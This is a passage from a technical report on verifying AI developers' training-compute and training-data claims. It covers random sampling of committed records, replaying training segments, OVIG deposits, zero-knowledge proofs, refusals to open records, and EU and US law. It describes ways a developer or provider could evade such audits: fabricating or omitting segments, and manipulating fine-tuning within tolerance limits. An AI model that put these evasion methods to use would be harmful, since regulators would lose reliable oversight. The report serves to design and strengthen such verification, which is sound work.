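For a claim that computation stayed under a threshold, the verifier should weight each record by the most computation it could omit, which is the capacity of its chips over the period it covers minus the stated operation count. Weighting by the stated count would give too little weight to records that omit a lot of computation. In the example with chips at a stated 40% of capacity, all the records together could omit up to 1.125×10^26 operations. The claim would be false if they omitted 10^25, which is 8.9% of that maximum, so the verifier again needs 33 openings. The weights are only as reliable as the chip-time figures, so the verifier needs an independent source for those figures.

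The IAEA manual uses game theory to derive a similar rule. If a diverter will exploit the weakest group of items, an inspector with a fixed number of checks should divide them among the groups in proportion to the amount of material in each. At one fuel plant, this rule assigns 479 checks to 12,000 large items and 477 to 47,760 small ones, because each group contains about 240 tonnes of uranium. Another 2,770 items contain only 1.2 tonnes in total and get three checks. The IAEA's usual formula, applied to each group separately, gives almost the same numbers: 470, 475 and three. For three ways of taking 1,500 kg from a mixture of groups, the manual calculates that these numbers of checks give inspectors a 4.3% to 4.9% chance of missing the diversion.

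The calculation treats all items within a group as having equal weight. Jaech and Donoho (*Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, 1989) note that this is rarely exactly true and show how to adjust the sample. Drawing by chip-hour avoids this problem because it needs no groups.

### Opening records in stages

If the verifier rejects a claim after any failure, it can open the records on its list in order and stop at the first faulty one. If 5% of the developer's records are faulty, it would open 19 on average instead of 59. If the developer is honest, the verifier still has to open every record on the list.

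A two-stage plan can also save work on honest developers when sound records sometimes fail. In the following plan, the verifier begins with 65 records:

- If none fail, it accepts the claim.
- If three or more fail, it rejects the claim.
- If one or two fail, it opens another 80 and accepts only if no more than two of the 145 have failed.

A developer with 5% of its records faulty passes 4.95% of the time. If 0.5% of sound records fail, an honest developer fails 3.1% of the time, and the verifier opens 87 records on average. The single-stage plan that allows two failures has a slightly lower false-alarm rate of 2.5%, but the verifier must always open 124 records. ISO 28596, an international standard for two-stage sampling, follows the same approach. According to ISO (2022), it gives a quick decision when the records are very good or very bad and requires larger samples only for those in between.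 The standard also adjusts the sample to how much the inspector already trusts the party being inspected.

In a fully sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the verifier decides after every record whether to stop. The verifier keeps a running likelihood ratio that compares a developer with 5% of its records failing to an honest one with 0.5% failing. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.05/0.005, or 10, and each pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.995, or about 0.955. The verifier accepts the claim once the ratio falls below 1/20 and rejects it once the ratio rises above 40, which keeps misses below 5% and false alarms below 2.5%. An honest developer with no failures passes after 65 records, and each failure means it needs about 50 more clean records.

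The developer and the verifier have to agree on the stopping rule before the draw. A verifier that may continue indefinitely can fail almost any developer, since an honest one with a 0.5% mismatch rate has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 299 openings. A verifier that favours the developer could stop while the results still look good. A longer sample doesn't require another seed, because the program that produced the first 65 record numbers can continue from where it stopped. But the developer must keep the weights for every record that the verifier might still open.

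After finding a clear fault, the verifier may want to know how widespread the problem is. If one of 59 opened records is faulty, the estimate for the whole set is about 170 faulty records, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 900. IAEA inspectors can calculate a follow-up sampling plan once they find a defect, and the 1982 manual also mentions checking every item in the group. Checking every training record would mean repeating the entire run.

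## Checking an opened record by repeating the computation

The verifier has to open fewer records if it can reliably tell faulty ones from sound ones. The most direct way to check a training segment is to replay it. The verifier loads the committed starting weights and optimizer state onto its own chips and runs the recorded steps on the same batches, in the same order and with the same code, settings and random seeds. It then compares the resulting weights to the ending weights in the record.

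A developer in the running example might report only half of a segment's operations. If its record lists only half of the batches it used, the replay will end at different weights. If the record lists all of them, the weights will match, but the verifier can count the operations during the replay and find that the developer underreported them. A replay also exposes a developer that trained on a forbidden dataset but recorded a permitted one, because training on different data produces different weights.

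### Why an honest replay does not match exactly

Chips store numbers with limited precision and round the result of every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A training step involves billions of additions, which a chip divides among thousands of small processors. The order of the additions can change from one run to the next on the same chip, and different chip models group them differently.

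The differences are tiny at first but build up, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches. The repeated run ended about 96% as far from the original as an independently trained model. When they instead repeated steps individually, starting each one from the original run's weights, the error was about 0.1% of that distance.

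The verifier therefore has to check one segment at a time and accept small differences. Nguyen and colleagues measure the difference relative to how far the replay moved the weights:

```
error = distance(replayed end, recorded end) / distance(replayed end, start)
```

Replaying an honestly recorded segment gives an error close to 0. If the developer skipped the segment and recorded the starting weights again as the ending weights, the error is exactly 1. The tolerance has to lie between these two values. Nguyen and colleagues set it by replaying segments of their own training run and multiplying the largest error by ten. Honest developers fail the check if the tolerance is too tight, but a dishonest developer can alter part of the computation if it is too loose. Longer segments usually need a looser tolerance because rounding differences build up for longer.

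Developers can also make their chips add numbers in a fixed order. When Jia and colleagues tried the standard software settings for this, the error over a whole run fell by about 40% for one model and not at all for another, and the settings lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Software has improved since. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a language model with seven billion weights can train on eight Nvidia H100 chips with results that repeat to the last bit, though 1.6% to 8.2% more slowly. The verifier would still need matching chips and software. One common way of splitting a large model across chips is also much harder to make exactly repeatable, and doing so currently reduces the communication speed between the chips by 64% to 89%.

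### Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data

Jia and colleagues designed Proof-of-Learning mainly for ownership disputes. Someone who steals a finished model has its final weights but not its training history, so the true owner can settle the dispute by producing that history. The same records let someone who outsources training to strangers' computers check the work. The trainer saves the model's weights at intervals, along with the order of the data, signatures of the data and the training settings. The trainer then encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and can have it timestamped.

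The verifier replays a fixed number of segments from each epoch, choosing those in which the weights moved furthest. Jia and colleagues reasoned that genuine training mostly moves the weights in small steps, and that a forger's errors are easier to see in large ones. The verifier also checks the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, the verifier uses a statistical test to check whether they look random. On average, one model failed this test after seven steps of training, and another after a single step. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.

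In 2023 Choi and colleagues adapted Proof-of-Learning for regulators as Proof-of-Training-Data. Proof-of-Learning only has to stop forgeries that cost less than the original training. A company hiding what it trained on may be willing to spend far more, so Proof-of-Training-Data has to withstand any computationally feasible forgery.

Choi and colleagues also added a test that the verifier can run on every segment. A language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage fades with further training. The verifier takes 1% of the data recorded for a segment and checks whether the model's advantage on that text peaks at the checkpoint where the segment ends. In experiments with GPT-2 and with models of up to a billion weights, the peak was usually there. The new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, and the verifier can then replay only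 the segments that look suspicious.

Replaying a segment of training can reveal extra data that the developer left out of the record, which the less computationally demanding test cannot do because the verifier does not know what text to try. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to the data for one segment of a GPT-2 run, the replayed weights differed from the recorded ones by measurably more than rounding could explain. But the verifier needs hardware capable of repeating a segment, which may be impractical if the developer's cluster is very large or unusual. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun a chosen segment itself and save checkpoints closer together, and the verifier could then pick among these shorter pieces. Their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the training data do not exist until the model generates them.

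Researchers have since found weaknesses in schemes of this kind. Two schemes from 2026, SciCheck and OVIG, draw segments at random instead of picking the largest updates.

### SciCheck on small networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on three kinds of network with roughly 100,000 to 500,000 weights. One sorted particle-physics data, one distinguished cats from dogs, and the third, an autoencoder, compressed and rebuilt images of handwritten digits. The verifier opened ten segments of 50 steps from each run.

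SciCheck also has a statistical check. The verifier trains a reference model and compares its gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, with summary figures that the developer reports for every step. Nguyen and colleagues tried cheating by reversing the sign of 10% to 50% of the gradient values, by corrupting the same share of the training data, and by stopping training early and fabricating the rest of the record.

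SciCheck caught every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data. That kind of cheating affects every step, so any segment the verifier opened was faulty. Fabrication affected only the end of the run, and the chance of missing it depended on how much the developer had made up:

| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass the replays, at most | Passed in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
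| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The predictions come from the detection formula with ten openings, and the ranges cover the three networks, with 45 runs each. The 49% is for the cat-and-dog classifier, where 22 of the 45 runs passed the check. In 21 of those, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment, although only 13 or 14 such runs were expected. In the other, the verifier opened a partly fabricated segment, but the developer had genuinely computed 35 of its 50 steps, and the error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65.

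The tolerance was this loose because the classifier's calculations do not repeat exactly on graphics chips. The method set the tolerance anywhere from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on which reference run the verifier used. Even so, the replays rejected about 3% of honest runs of this network, and the statistical check raised the total to 4.4%. SciCheck rejected no honest runs of the other two networks.

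The statistical check contributed little. Replays alone were as accurate as the full procedure on two networks and slightly more accurate on the classifier. A developer that fabricates part of a run can report lightly altered copies of its real statistics for that part, and none of the detectors distinguished such runs from honest ones much better than chance.

The statistical check also used most of the computing. Verifying one run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the model once, mainly because the verifier had to train its reference model. The ten replays took at most 1.4 seconds. For a large model, the verifier could skip the reference run and lose little, though it would still need some honest segments to set the tolerance.

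Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they drew the ten segments at the start of each run, not after a commitment, and did not build the ledger that would hold the commitments. This made no difference in their tests because the forgers ignored the draw, but a real developer could exploit draws revealed epoch by epoch or the missing links between segments. They also acknowledge that they tested only one way of fabricating a run and did not test forgers who design records to survive a replay.

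### OVIG on outsourced fine-tuning

OVIG addresses several of these problems for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. A committee replays training intervals drawn after the provider commits to its checkpoints, which must form one sequence from the declared model to the delivered one. Each checkpoint appears once in the commitment, as both the end of one interval and the start of the next, so the provider cannot splice in an interval from another run. Any weights the job was not supposed to change must be the same in the declared and delivered models.

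Su and colleagues also replaced the tolerance on weights with one on gradients. A committee member replays the interval, then computes the gradient on one batch of data twice, once at the replayed ending weights and once at the recorded ones. It subtracts the two gradients value by value and computes several percentiles of the sizes of the differences, such as the median and the 90th. The interval fails if any percentile exceeds its own limit.

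The check compares gradients because training software often clips or rescales them before applying them, which can shrink the trace that cheating leaves in the weights. It uses percentiles of the differences because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few values. To set the limits, Su and colleagues replayed honest training on ten models of graphics chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and tripled the largest differences they saw. Comparing all 25 million gradient values took 7.3 seconds per check. A random sample of 200,000 gave nearly the same percentiles in 0.04 seconds.

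The tests covered four shortcuts: leaving out a tenth of a batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision than promised and altering the input data. The tests used two language models (Qwen3-4B and BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion). The check caught every shortcut in every model and raised no false alarms. Over one-step intervals, the shortcuts produced average differences of about 700 to 2.4 million times the limit.

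A provider that knows the limits can try to cheat while staying within them. In one experiment, a provider tried to change Qwen3-4B's answers in 100 chosen cases where the model was nearly undecided. It changed 86 answers with no check and none when it had to stay within OVIG's limits. With a tolerance based on the distance between weights, the success rate rose from zero for one-step intervals to 31% for 400-step intervals and 100% for 2,000-step intervals. Testing the finished model is no substitute for these checks, because Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy differed by only 0.024 percentage points after a similar manipulation succeeded on all ten targets.

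These are strong results for fine-tuning, but the experiments did not cover training a large model from scratch. In most of the Qwen3-4B tests, the provider trained about 25 million of the model's four billion weights, although honest replays also stayed within the limits when the provider trained about a billion. The limits come from experiments, so they may stop working after a large change to the model, software or chips. Su and colleagues also leave out attacks on the optimizer state and assume that most of the committee is honest.

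When a million-step job is divided into 2,000-step intervals, a five-member committee that opens 25 of the 500 intervals adds 14.3% to the total computation. Opening 1% of the intervals adds 3.1%, and opening 10% adds 28.4%. Short intervals add far more computation because the committee has to load and check a new set of weights for each one. With one-step intervals, opening 5% would raise the total to more than 16 times the computation needed for training alone.

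### How large a deposit must be

OVIG relies on money as well as detection. The provider puts down a deposit, which it loses along with its payment if any opened interval fails. Let p be the probability that the audit catches a cheating provider and η the probability that it wrongly fails an honest one. The customer pays R, and the provider stands to lose a deposit of L. Honest training costs C, cheating costs C′, and V is whatever else the provider gains if its cheating succeeds. The expected profits are:

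```
honest:     (1 − η)R − C − ηL
cheating:   (1 − p)(R + V) − C′ − pL
```

Honesty pays better when the upper line is larger than the lower one, which rearranges to

```
(p − η)(R + L) > (C − C′) + (1 − p)V
```

The left side is the extra loss a cheating provider can expect from the audit. The right side is what it saves on computing plus its expected gain from going undetected. If p is no larger than η, honest providers fail the audit at least as often as cheating ones, and no deposit can make honesty the better choice.

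A regulator could use the same inequality to set a deposit or fine. Suppose that a false compute claim is worth $100 million to a developer and saves it nothing on computing. The regulator pays the developer nothing, and honest developers fail 0.5% of the time:

| Chance of catching a false claim | Deposit needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | $5.3 million |
| 50% | $101 million |
| 5.7% | $1.8 billion |

The 5.7% is the chance that 59 openings will find at least one of the ten faulty records among 10,000. A deposit can in theory make up for such a weak check, but an honest developer would then face an expected loss of about $9 million from false alarms alone. In the fine-tuning example of Su and colleagues, the deposit falls from about $2,436 when the committee opens 1% of the intervals to $493 at 5% and $256 at 10%. They recommend opening 5% or 10%.

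The calculation assumes that the provider cares only about money and that the customer can estimate V. A state hiding a military project from a rival might value success more than any deposit it would agree to put down.

### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show, without revealing the data, that it carried out a stated computation on committed data. The verifier can check the proof in seconds or less. If the developer supplied a proof for every training step, the verifier would not have to pick records, repeat any training or see the weights.

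The proofs are slow to produce because the software has to translate each operation into exact equations and account for every intermediate value, which takes far more work than the operation itself. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured the proving time for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights fixed. For a model with seven billion weights and an input of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), proving one step took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as the step itself. For a model with 13 billion weights, it took 327 seconds and more memory than a 40-gigabyte chip has. The developers of the system they tested report a slowdown closer to 1,000 times.

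Full training is harder to prove because every weight changes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving full training would take roughly 500,000 times as much work as the training itself.

Even with a slowdown of 1,000 times, the 25,000 chips in the running example would need about 285 years to prove the whole run. Proving only the 59 randomly drawn records would take nearly six times as much computing as the original run, while replaying them takes 0.6% of that run's computing. Most existing proof systems also convert the model to whole-number arithmetic first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

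Liang and colleagues test the finished model instead of checking the training steps. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on them. For the operations that the prototype covers, this took 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long training lasted. The method suits claims about what a model can do, but not about how much computing or which data went into it.

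Xia and colleagues also suggest combining proofs with sampling. A developer could commit to its intermediate results as it trains and produce proofs only for randomly selected steps. They describe an existing system that works this way but uses secure hardware instead of proofs. It repeats the selected pieces of a fine-tuning job inside a protected part of a chip, which adds 11% to 36% overhead to training. The verifier doesn't have to see the model, but it has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

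The blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues applies the same approach to training large models from scratch. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and model design before training, then publishes hashes of intermediate results from every layer at every step. Devices on the network cables independently record hashes of the traffic between machines. When the verifier selects a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips and proves that a random sample of the calculations is correct. The proof uses the same arithmetic as the chips.

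They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs, not counting the proofs, and that a working prototype is about three years away. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

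## Targeted choice, refusals and the legal power to choose

A random draw ignores any tip, odd figure or past experience that could point the verifier to a faulty record.

### Following a suspicion

Suppose that ten of the 10,000 records cover training on a forbidden dataset. A verifier who opens records at random must open 2,588 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Now suppose a former employee tells the verifier that the developer used the dataset on day 40 of the run. That day has 96 records, and if the tip is right, opening 24 of them at random gives the same 95% chance.

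The verifier learns little about the rest of the run from this result. If the 24 records are clean, the verifier has tested the tip, but the other 9,904 records could contain any number of faults. If six of the 24 fail, the verifier can't conclude that a quarter of the run is faulty, because it looked where it expected trouble. When an inspector picks 59 records by judgement, nobody can calculate the chance of a miss, because it depends on how well the developer guessed the inspector's habits.

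Free choice also lets a verifier from a rival state claim to be suspicious of exactly the segments it would like to copy.

A verifier that always follows its suspicions may also form wrong beliefs about which warning signs matter. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies insurers that investigate only the claims their model rates as most likely to be fraudulent, then update the model with the results. In one simulation, each claim has two warning signs scored from 0 to 1. Both have a true weight of 1, but the insurer starts out believing that the weights are 2 and 1. It always investigates a claim with the top score on both signs, so the results let it estimate the sum of the weights but not the difference between them. After 1,000 investigations, its estimates have settled on wrong values.

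Revelas and colleagues correct this by drawing claims at random, with probabilities proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. The insurer still looks mostly at suspicious claims, but it sees enough variety to tell the two signs apart. In the same simulation, its estimates settled around the true weights. The evidence comes from simulations, and the general conditions under which the method works remain a conjecture. The model also leaves out fraudsters who adapt to the insurer's habits, and a developer would adapt to a verifier's.

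### Adding a random part

Audits often combine targeted choice with sampling. Financial auditors examine the entries that worry them, such as unusually large ones, and draw a sample from the rest. They don't generalize from the first group to the second. The US tax authority, the IRS, uses a score based on past results to pick returns for audit, and also audits a random sample, partly to keep the score accurate.

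For training records, the verifier could open 20 records it finds suspicious and then 59 drawn at random from the other 9,980. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 are faulty. If any of the 20 is faulty, the verifier will find it. If not, all 500 are in the remaining pool, and the random draw misses all of them at most 4.8% of the time. The guarantee therefore holds however bad the verifier's hunches are, as long as it still draws all 59 at random. The verifier must wait for the developer's Merkle root before naming the 20, just as it must before the draw.

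The extra openings make false alarms more likely. If 0.5% of sound records fail a replay, an honest developer's chance of at least one failure rises from 26% with 59 openings to 33% with 79. The chance could rise further if odd-looking records, such as those around a crash, are also harder to replay. To keep the verifier from using targeted openings to search for secrets, the two sides can cap the number of these openings and require a written reason for each.

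The verifier can also weight the draw toward records it finds suspicious, as Revelas and colleagues propose for insurers. Suppose that each pick has an even chance of coming from the whole set or from the 1,000 most suspicious records. If half of the 500 faulty records are among those 1,000, each pick finds a fault with probability 15%, and 19 picks are enough for 95% detection. If none of the faulty records are among them, the probability falls to 2.5% and the verifier needs 119 picks. The verifier doesn't know which case applies, so it has to plan for 119 picks to guarantee 95% detection. It should fix the odds after the root appears and before the seed does, so that neither side can adapt to the other.

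### When both parties know the records

*Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) shows how two opponents who both know what is in a collection can pick a more representative sample than random selection would. Its applications include juries and mass lawsuits. A US judge who faces thousands of similar claims against one company may first hold a few trials to help estimate what the rest are worth. The plaintiffs want to try the strongest cases and the company the weakest.

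Take 15 cases, ranked from 1 for the weakest to 15 for the strongest, of which the judge will try three:

1. The plaintiffs sort the cases into one group of three and two groups of five, leaving two cases out.
2. The company picks one case from each group.

The plaintiffs know that the company will pick the weakest case in each group, so their best plan is to put cases 13 to 15 in the small group, 8 to 12 in another and 3 to 7 in the third. The company then picks 13, 8 and 3, which are the middle cases of the strongest five, the middle five and the weakest five. If the two sides swap roles, the result is the same three cases.

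Cohen and colleagues prove that, by three standard statistical measures, no other sample of the same size follows the full ranking more closely. In a simulation with 972 items, 12 items chosen this way were as representative as a random sample of about 259, by one of these measures.

The method relies on both sides knowing the ranking, but a verifier doesn't know which records are faulty. If the developer forms the groups, the verifier can only pick blindly. If the verifier forms them and the developer picks, the developer will take a clean record from every group that has one. A verifier that could rank the records by how faulty they are wouldn't need a sample, because it could name a faulty record directly.

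However, Cohen and colleagues also describe a version for a single informed party, who sorts the items into groups of equal size before one item is drawn at random from each. The way the party sorts the items can't change the expected average of the sample.

This version could work for training records. After committing to its records but before the seed appears, the developer would sort the 10,000 records into 59 groups of 169 or 170. A developer with 500 faulty records would do best to spread them evenly across the groups. It would then escape detection about 4.85% of the time, almost the same as in an ordinary draw. If it packed them into three groups, the draw would be certain to find one. An honest developer could protect some of its secrets by putting 20 especially sensitive records into one group, because the verifier would open at most one of them.

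### When the developer declines to open a record

Suppose the regulator draws 59 records and the developer opens 56, all clean. The developer says that it has lost the checkpoint for one of the other three, that legal privilege covers another, and that opening the last would reveal a trade secret. All three explanations may be true, but a developer with three faulty records on the list could give the same explanations.

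If the regulator overlooks up to three refusals, a developer with 500 faulty records can pass by refusing to open the faulty ones whenever the randomly drawn list contains three or fewer. Its chance of passing is then 66%, compared with 20% if the regulator allows one refusal and 4.8% if it allows none. Overlooking refusals lets the developer again decide which records the regulator sees.

The refusals also weaken the evidence from the records the developer does open. Suppose any developer has 500 truly sensitive records and refuses to open them. An honest developer then refuses exactly three out of 59 requests with probability 23%. A dishonest developer that also refuses to open another 500 faulty records refuses exactly three with probability 8.9%. The likelihood ratio in favour of honesty is therefore about 2.6, whereas it would have been nearly 21 if the developer had opened all 59 records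 and none had been faulty.

| How the regulator treats refusals | Chance of escape with 59 drawn and 500 faulty | Records to draw for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks up to three | 66% | 153 |
| Counts each one as a failure | 4.8% | 59 |
| Has a trusted third party open the record | 4.8%, if the third party is honest | 59 |

Election auditors use the rule in the second row. Officials list how many ballots each container holds, and the auditors draw ballots from that list. The draw may point to the 142nd ballot in a container that turns out to hold only 140. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, tell auditors to treat the missing ballot as if it showed whatever would most undermine the reported result. In an audit that compares paper ballots with the machine's reading of them, the auditors assume that the machine overstated the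 winner's margin by two votes, the largest error one ballot can cause.

Bañuelos and Stark prove that with this rule, missing ballots never make the audit more likely to confirm a wrong result. Auditors have to assume the worst only about ballots they draw and can't find. The proof requires an upper bound on the total number of ballots, but not the exact number missing. *MERGE* (2024), a design for voting in person at remote locations, uses the same rule for paper ballots delayed or lost in the post.

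The rule has the same advantage for training records, because the regulator doesn't need to judge the developer's excuses. But it is harsher here than in an election audit, where a few missing ballots lead to a larger sample and at worst a full count, which settles the result. Under a rule that allows no failures, the regulator would reject a true claim over a single lost checkpoint on the list, so the developer has good reason to keep backups.

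A regulator that wants to forgive occasional losses can use a plan that allows a few failures and count refusals as failures. Allowing three requires the 153 draws in the table. In Wald's sequential test, which compares a 5% failure rate with a 0.5% rate, 56 clean records and three refusals bring the likelihood ratio to about 75, above the threshold of 40 at which the test rejects the claim.

Privileged and sensitive records need a different solution. The developer knows about them in advance, so it can declare them exempt when it publishes the root, before it knows which records the draw will select. Suppose it exempts 300. In the example, a false compute claim requires at least 889 faulty records if the chips already ran at 40% of capacity, so at least 589 of them must be among the other 9,700. The regulator can still reach 95% detection by opening 48 records instead of 33. Exemptions don't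 work for a claim that the run never used a certain dataset, because the developer could include every segment that used it in the 300.

The remaining option is to open the record to a third party that both sides trust. The third party checks that the record matches the root, replays it and tells the regulator only whether it passed, so the regulator never sees the secret. The developer still can't influence the selection. But the regulator depends on the third party's honesty and skill, and the third party needs suitable chips. The two sides can name the third party before the draw so that the developer can't pick a lenient one after seeing the list.

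### What the EU AI Act allows

A regulator needs a contract or a law to make a developer publish a root or open the records on a list. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to providing this power. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and require corrective measures. The Commission can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

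Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that the act requires providers to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, the information wanted and the deadline. The Commission therefore chooses what to ask for, and a developer risks a fine if its answer is incomplete or misleading. The Commission's *Article 91* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after the latest amendments.

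Article 91 does not mention commitments or random draws, but the Commission could try to arrange both with two successive requests. It would first ask for a Merkle root and the number of records. After an agreed beacon value was published, it would ask for the records selected using that value. This reading is untested, and a developer could object that it would have to create a root rather than supply information it already holds.

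The Commission would also have to tie its requests to an obligation in the act. For a compute claim, it could cite the duty to document the computation used in training. That figure matters because the act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. But the act doesn't require developers to keep a checkpoint for every segment, so the developer might truthfully answer that the records no longer exist.

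Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, either to assess compliance when the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The article suits tests of the finished model better than replays of its training, but such experts could serve as the third party that opens sensitive records.

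Article 78 requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets and to request only data strictly necessary for their task. This restricts speculative requests but doesn't give developers a general right to withhold trade secrets. A request for 59 randomly drawn records would probably be easier to defend as necessary than a request for all 10,000.

### How the Commission has used its powers

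In the year before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission received information from providers and held technical dialogues with them about compliance. Its first formal requests followed on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reported on 1 September 2026 that the requests went to dozens of companies.

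The requests came after several incidents involving AI agents. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

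Known incidents prompted these targeted questions, and the companies write the answers. The reported questions include no request for a commitment to training records or for a random selection from them. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers object that the act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop the ability to verify such claims, including those about compute.

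That would take staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, one of the three groups, found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 mostly lets developers choose what to disclose. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

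Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General could also demand records while investigating a suspected violation. That would be a targeted choice, perhaps prompted by a tip from an employee covered by the law's whistleblower protections. SB 53 gives no agency a routine power to inspect training records, so a regulator could not use it to demand a commitment and a random draw from every developer.

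New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state has not yet been able to enforce it. It resembles SB 53 but sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The act itself does not require commitments or draws. The department can issue rules under the act, but it is unclear whether those rules could require either.

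Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the law puts no specific agency in charge and does not provide for auditing or verification. The state would probably have to enforce it under its general unfair competition law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. A developer might risk those penalties rather than publish details that could help copyright owners sue it.

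Shen and colleagues also report that the US Food and Drug Administration tested randomly chosen food products in 1994 and found that 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless both stopped checking labels by random sampling.

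## Omitted records and other faults that sampling misses

In the running example, the developer hid a little over 10^25 operations by falsifying 1,112 of its 10,000 records. Leaving work out of the records is safer for the developer. Suppose it ran 11,112 segments over about 116 days, slightly more than 10^26 operations in all. It commits only the first 10,000 and presents the model from that point as the finished one. The other 1,112 segments, perhaps its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, appear nowhere in the records.

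Every committed record is now true and will pass a replay. The verifier will find nothing wrong whether it opens 29 records or all 10,000, because it draws numbers from 1 to N and the missing segments have no number. The developer's claim to be under the threshold is still false, because the records leave out 10% of the computation. Comparing the last record with the deployed model could expose the omission, but not if the developer keeps the fully trained version for its own use.

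### Starting from something other than the records

Financial auditors choose where to start according to the error they are looking for. To test whether recorded sales happened, they pick entries in the ledger and look for the documents behind them. ACCA, an international body of accountants, calls this a test of occurrence, which detects overstatement. To find purchases missing from the ledger, auditors need a test of completeness. For this, ACCA advises starting from the underlying documents and checking that each one has an entry.

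An auditor can examine every recorded item and still miss a serious error by using a test that cannot detect it, according to *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees US auditors. The standard gives the example of asking customers to confirm the debts on a company's books, which will not reveal debts missing from the books. Monetary-unit sampling has the same weakness because an unrecorded invoice adds no dollars to the total being sampled, so it cannot be drawn.

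A verifier of training records therefore needs a list that doesn't depend on what the developer writes down. Chip time is the best candidate. Baker and colleagues point out that high-end AI chips have few other uses and need a lot of space and power, whereas data and algorithms are easy to hide.

### Sampling chip-days

Suppose the verifier lists each chip the developer had on each day of the period, about 2.9 million chip-days in all. After the developer publishes its root, a seed determines which 29 of them to check. For each one, such as chip 17,204 on day 110, the developer has to show which committed records account for that chip's work that day. The records must therefore include chip serial numbers as well as chip-hours. At this stage the verifier only has to read the chip-time fields and doesn't need to replay anything.

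The omitted segments took up the last 11.6 days, so 10% of the chip-days have no record. As with faulty records, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding the gap with 29 draws.

The result assumes that all chip-days contain about the same amount of computation. If the developer ran the omitted 10% of the computation on chips four times as fast as the rest, that work would fill only 2.7% of the chip-days, and 29 draws would find it 55% of the time. The verifier can correct for this by weighting each chip-day by the chip's capacity.

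It also assumes that the chips did no other work. If the developer had 250,000 chips during the same period, most of them serving customers, the missing work would make up 1% of the chip-days and the verifier would need 299 draws. The developer could also say that chip 17,204 was idle or under repair. It should have to commit to such explanations in advance, as records of idle time and other work. A made-up explanation would then be a false record, which the verifier could draw and check.

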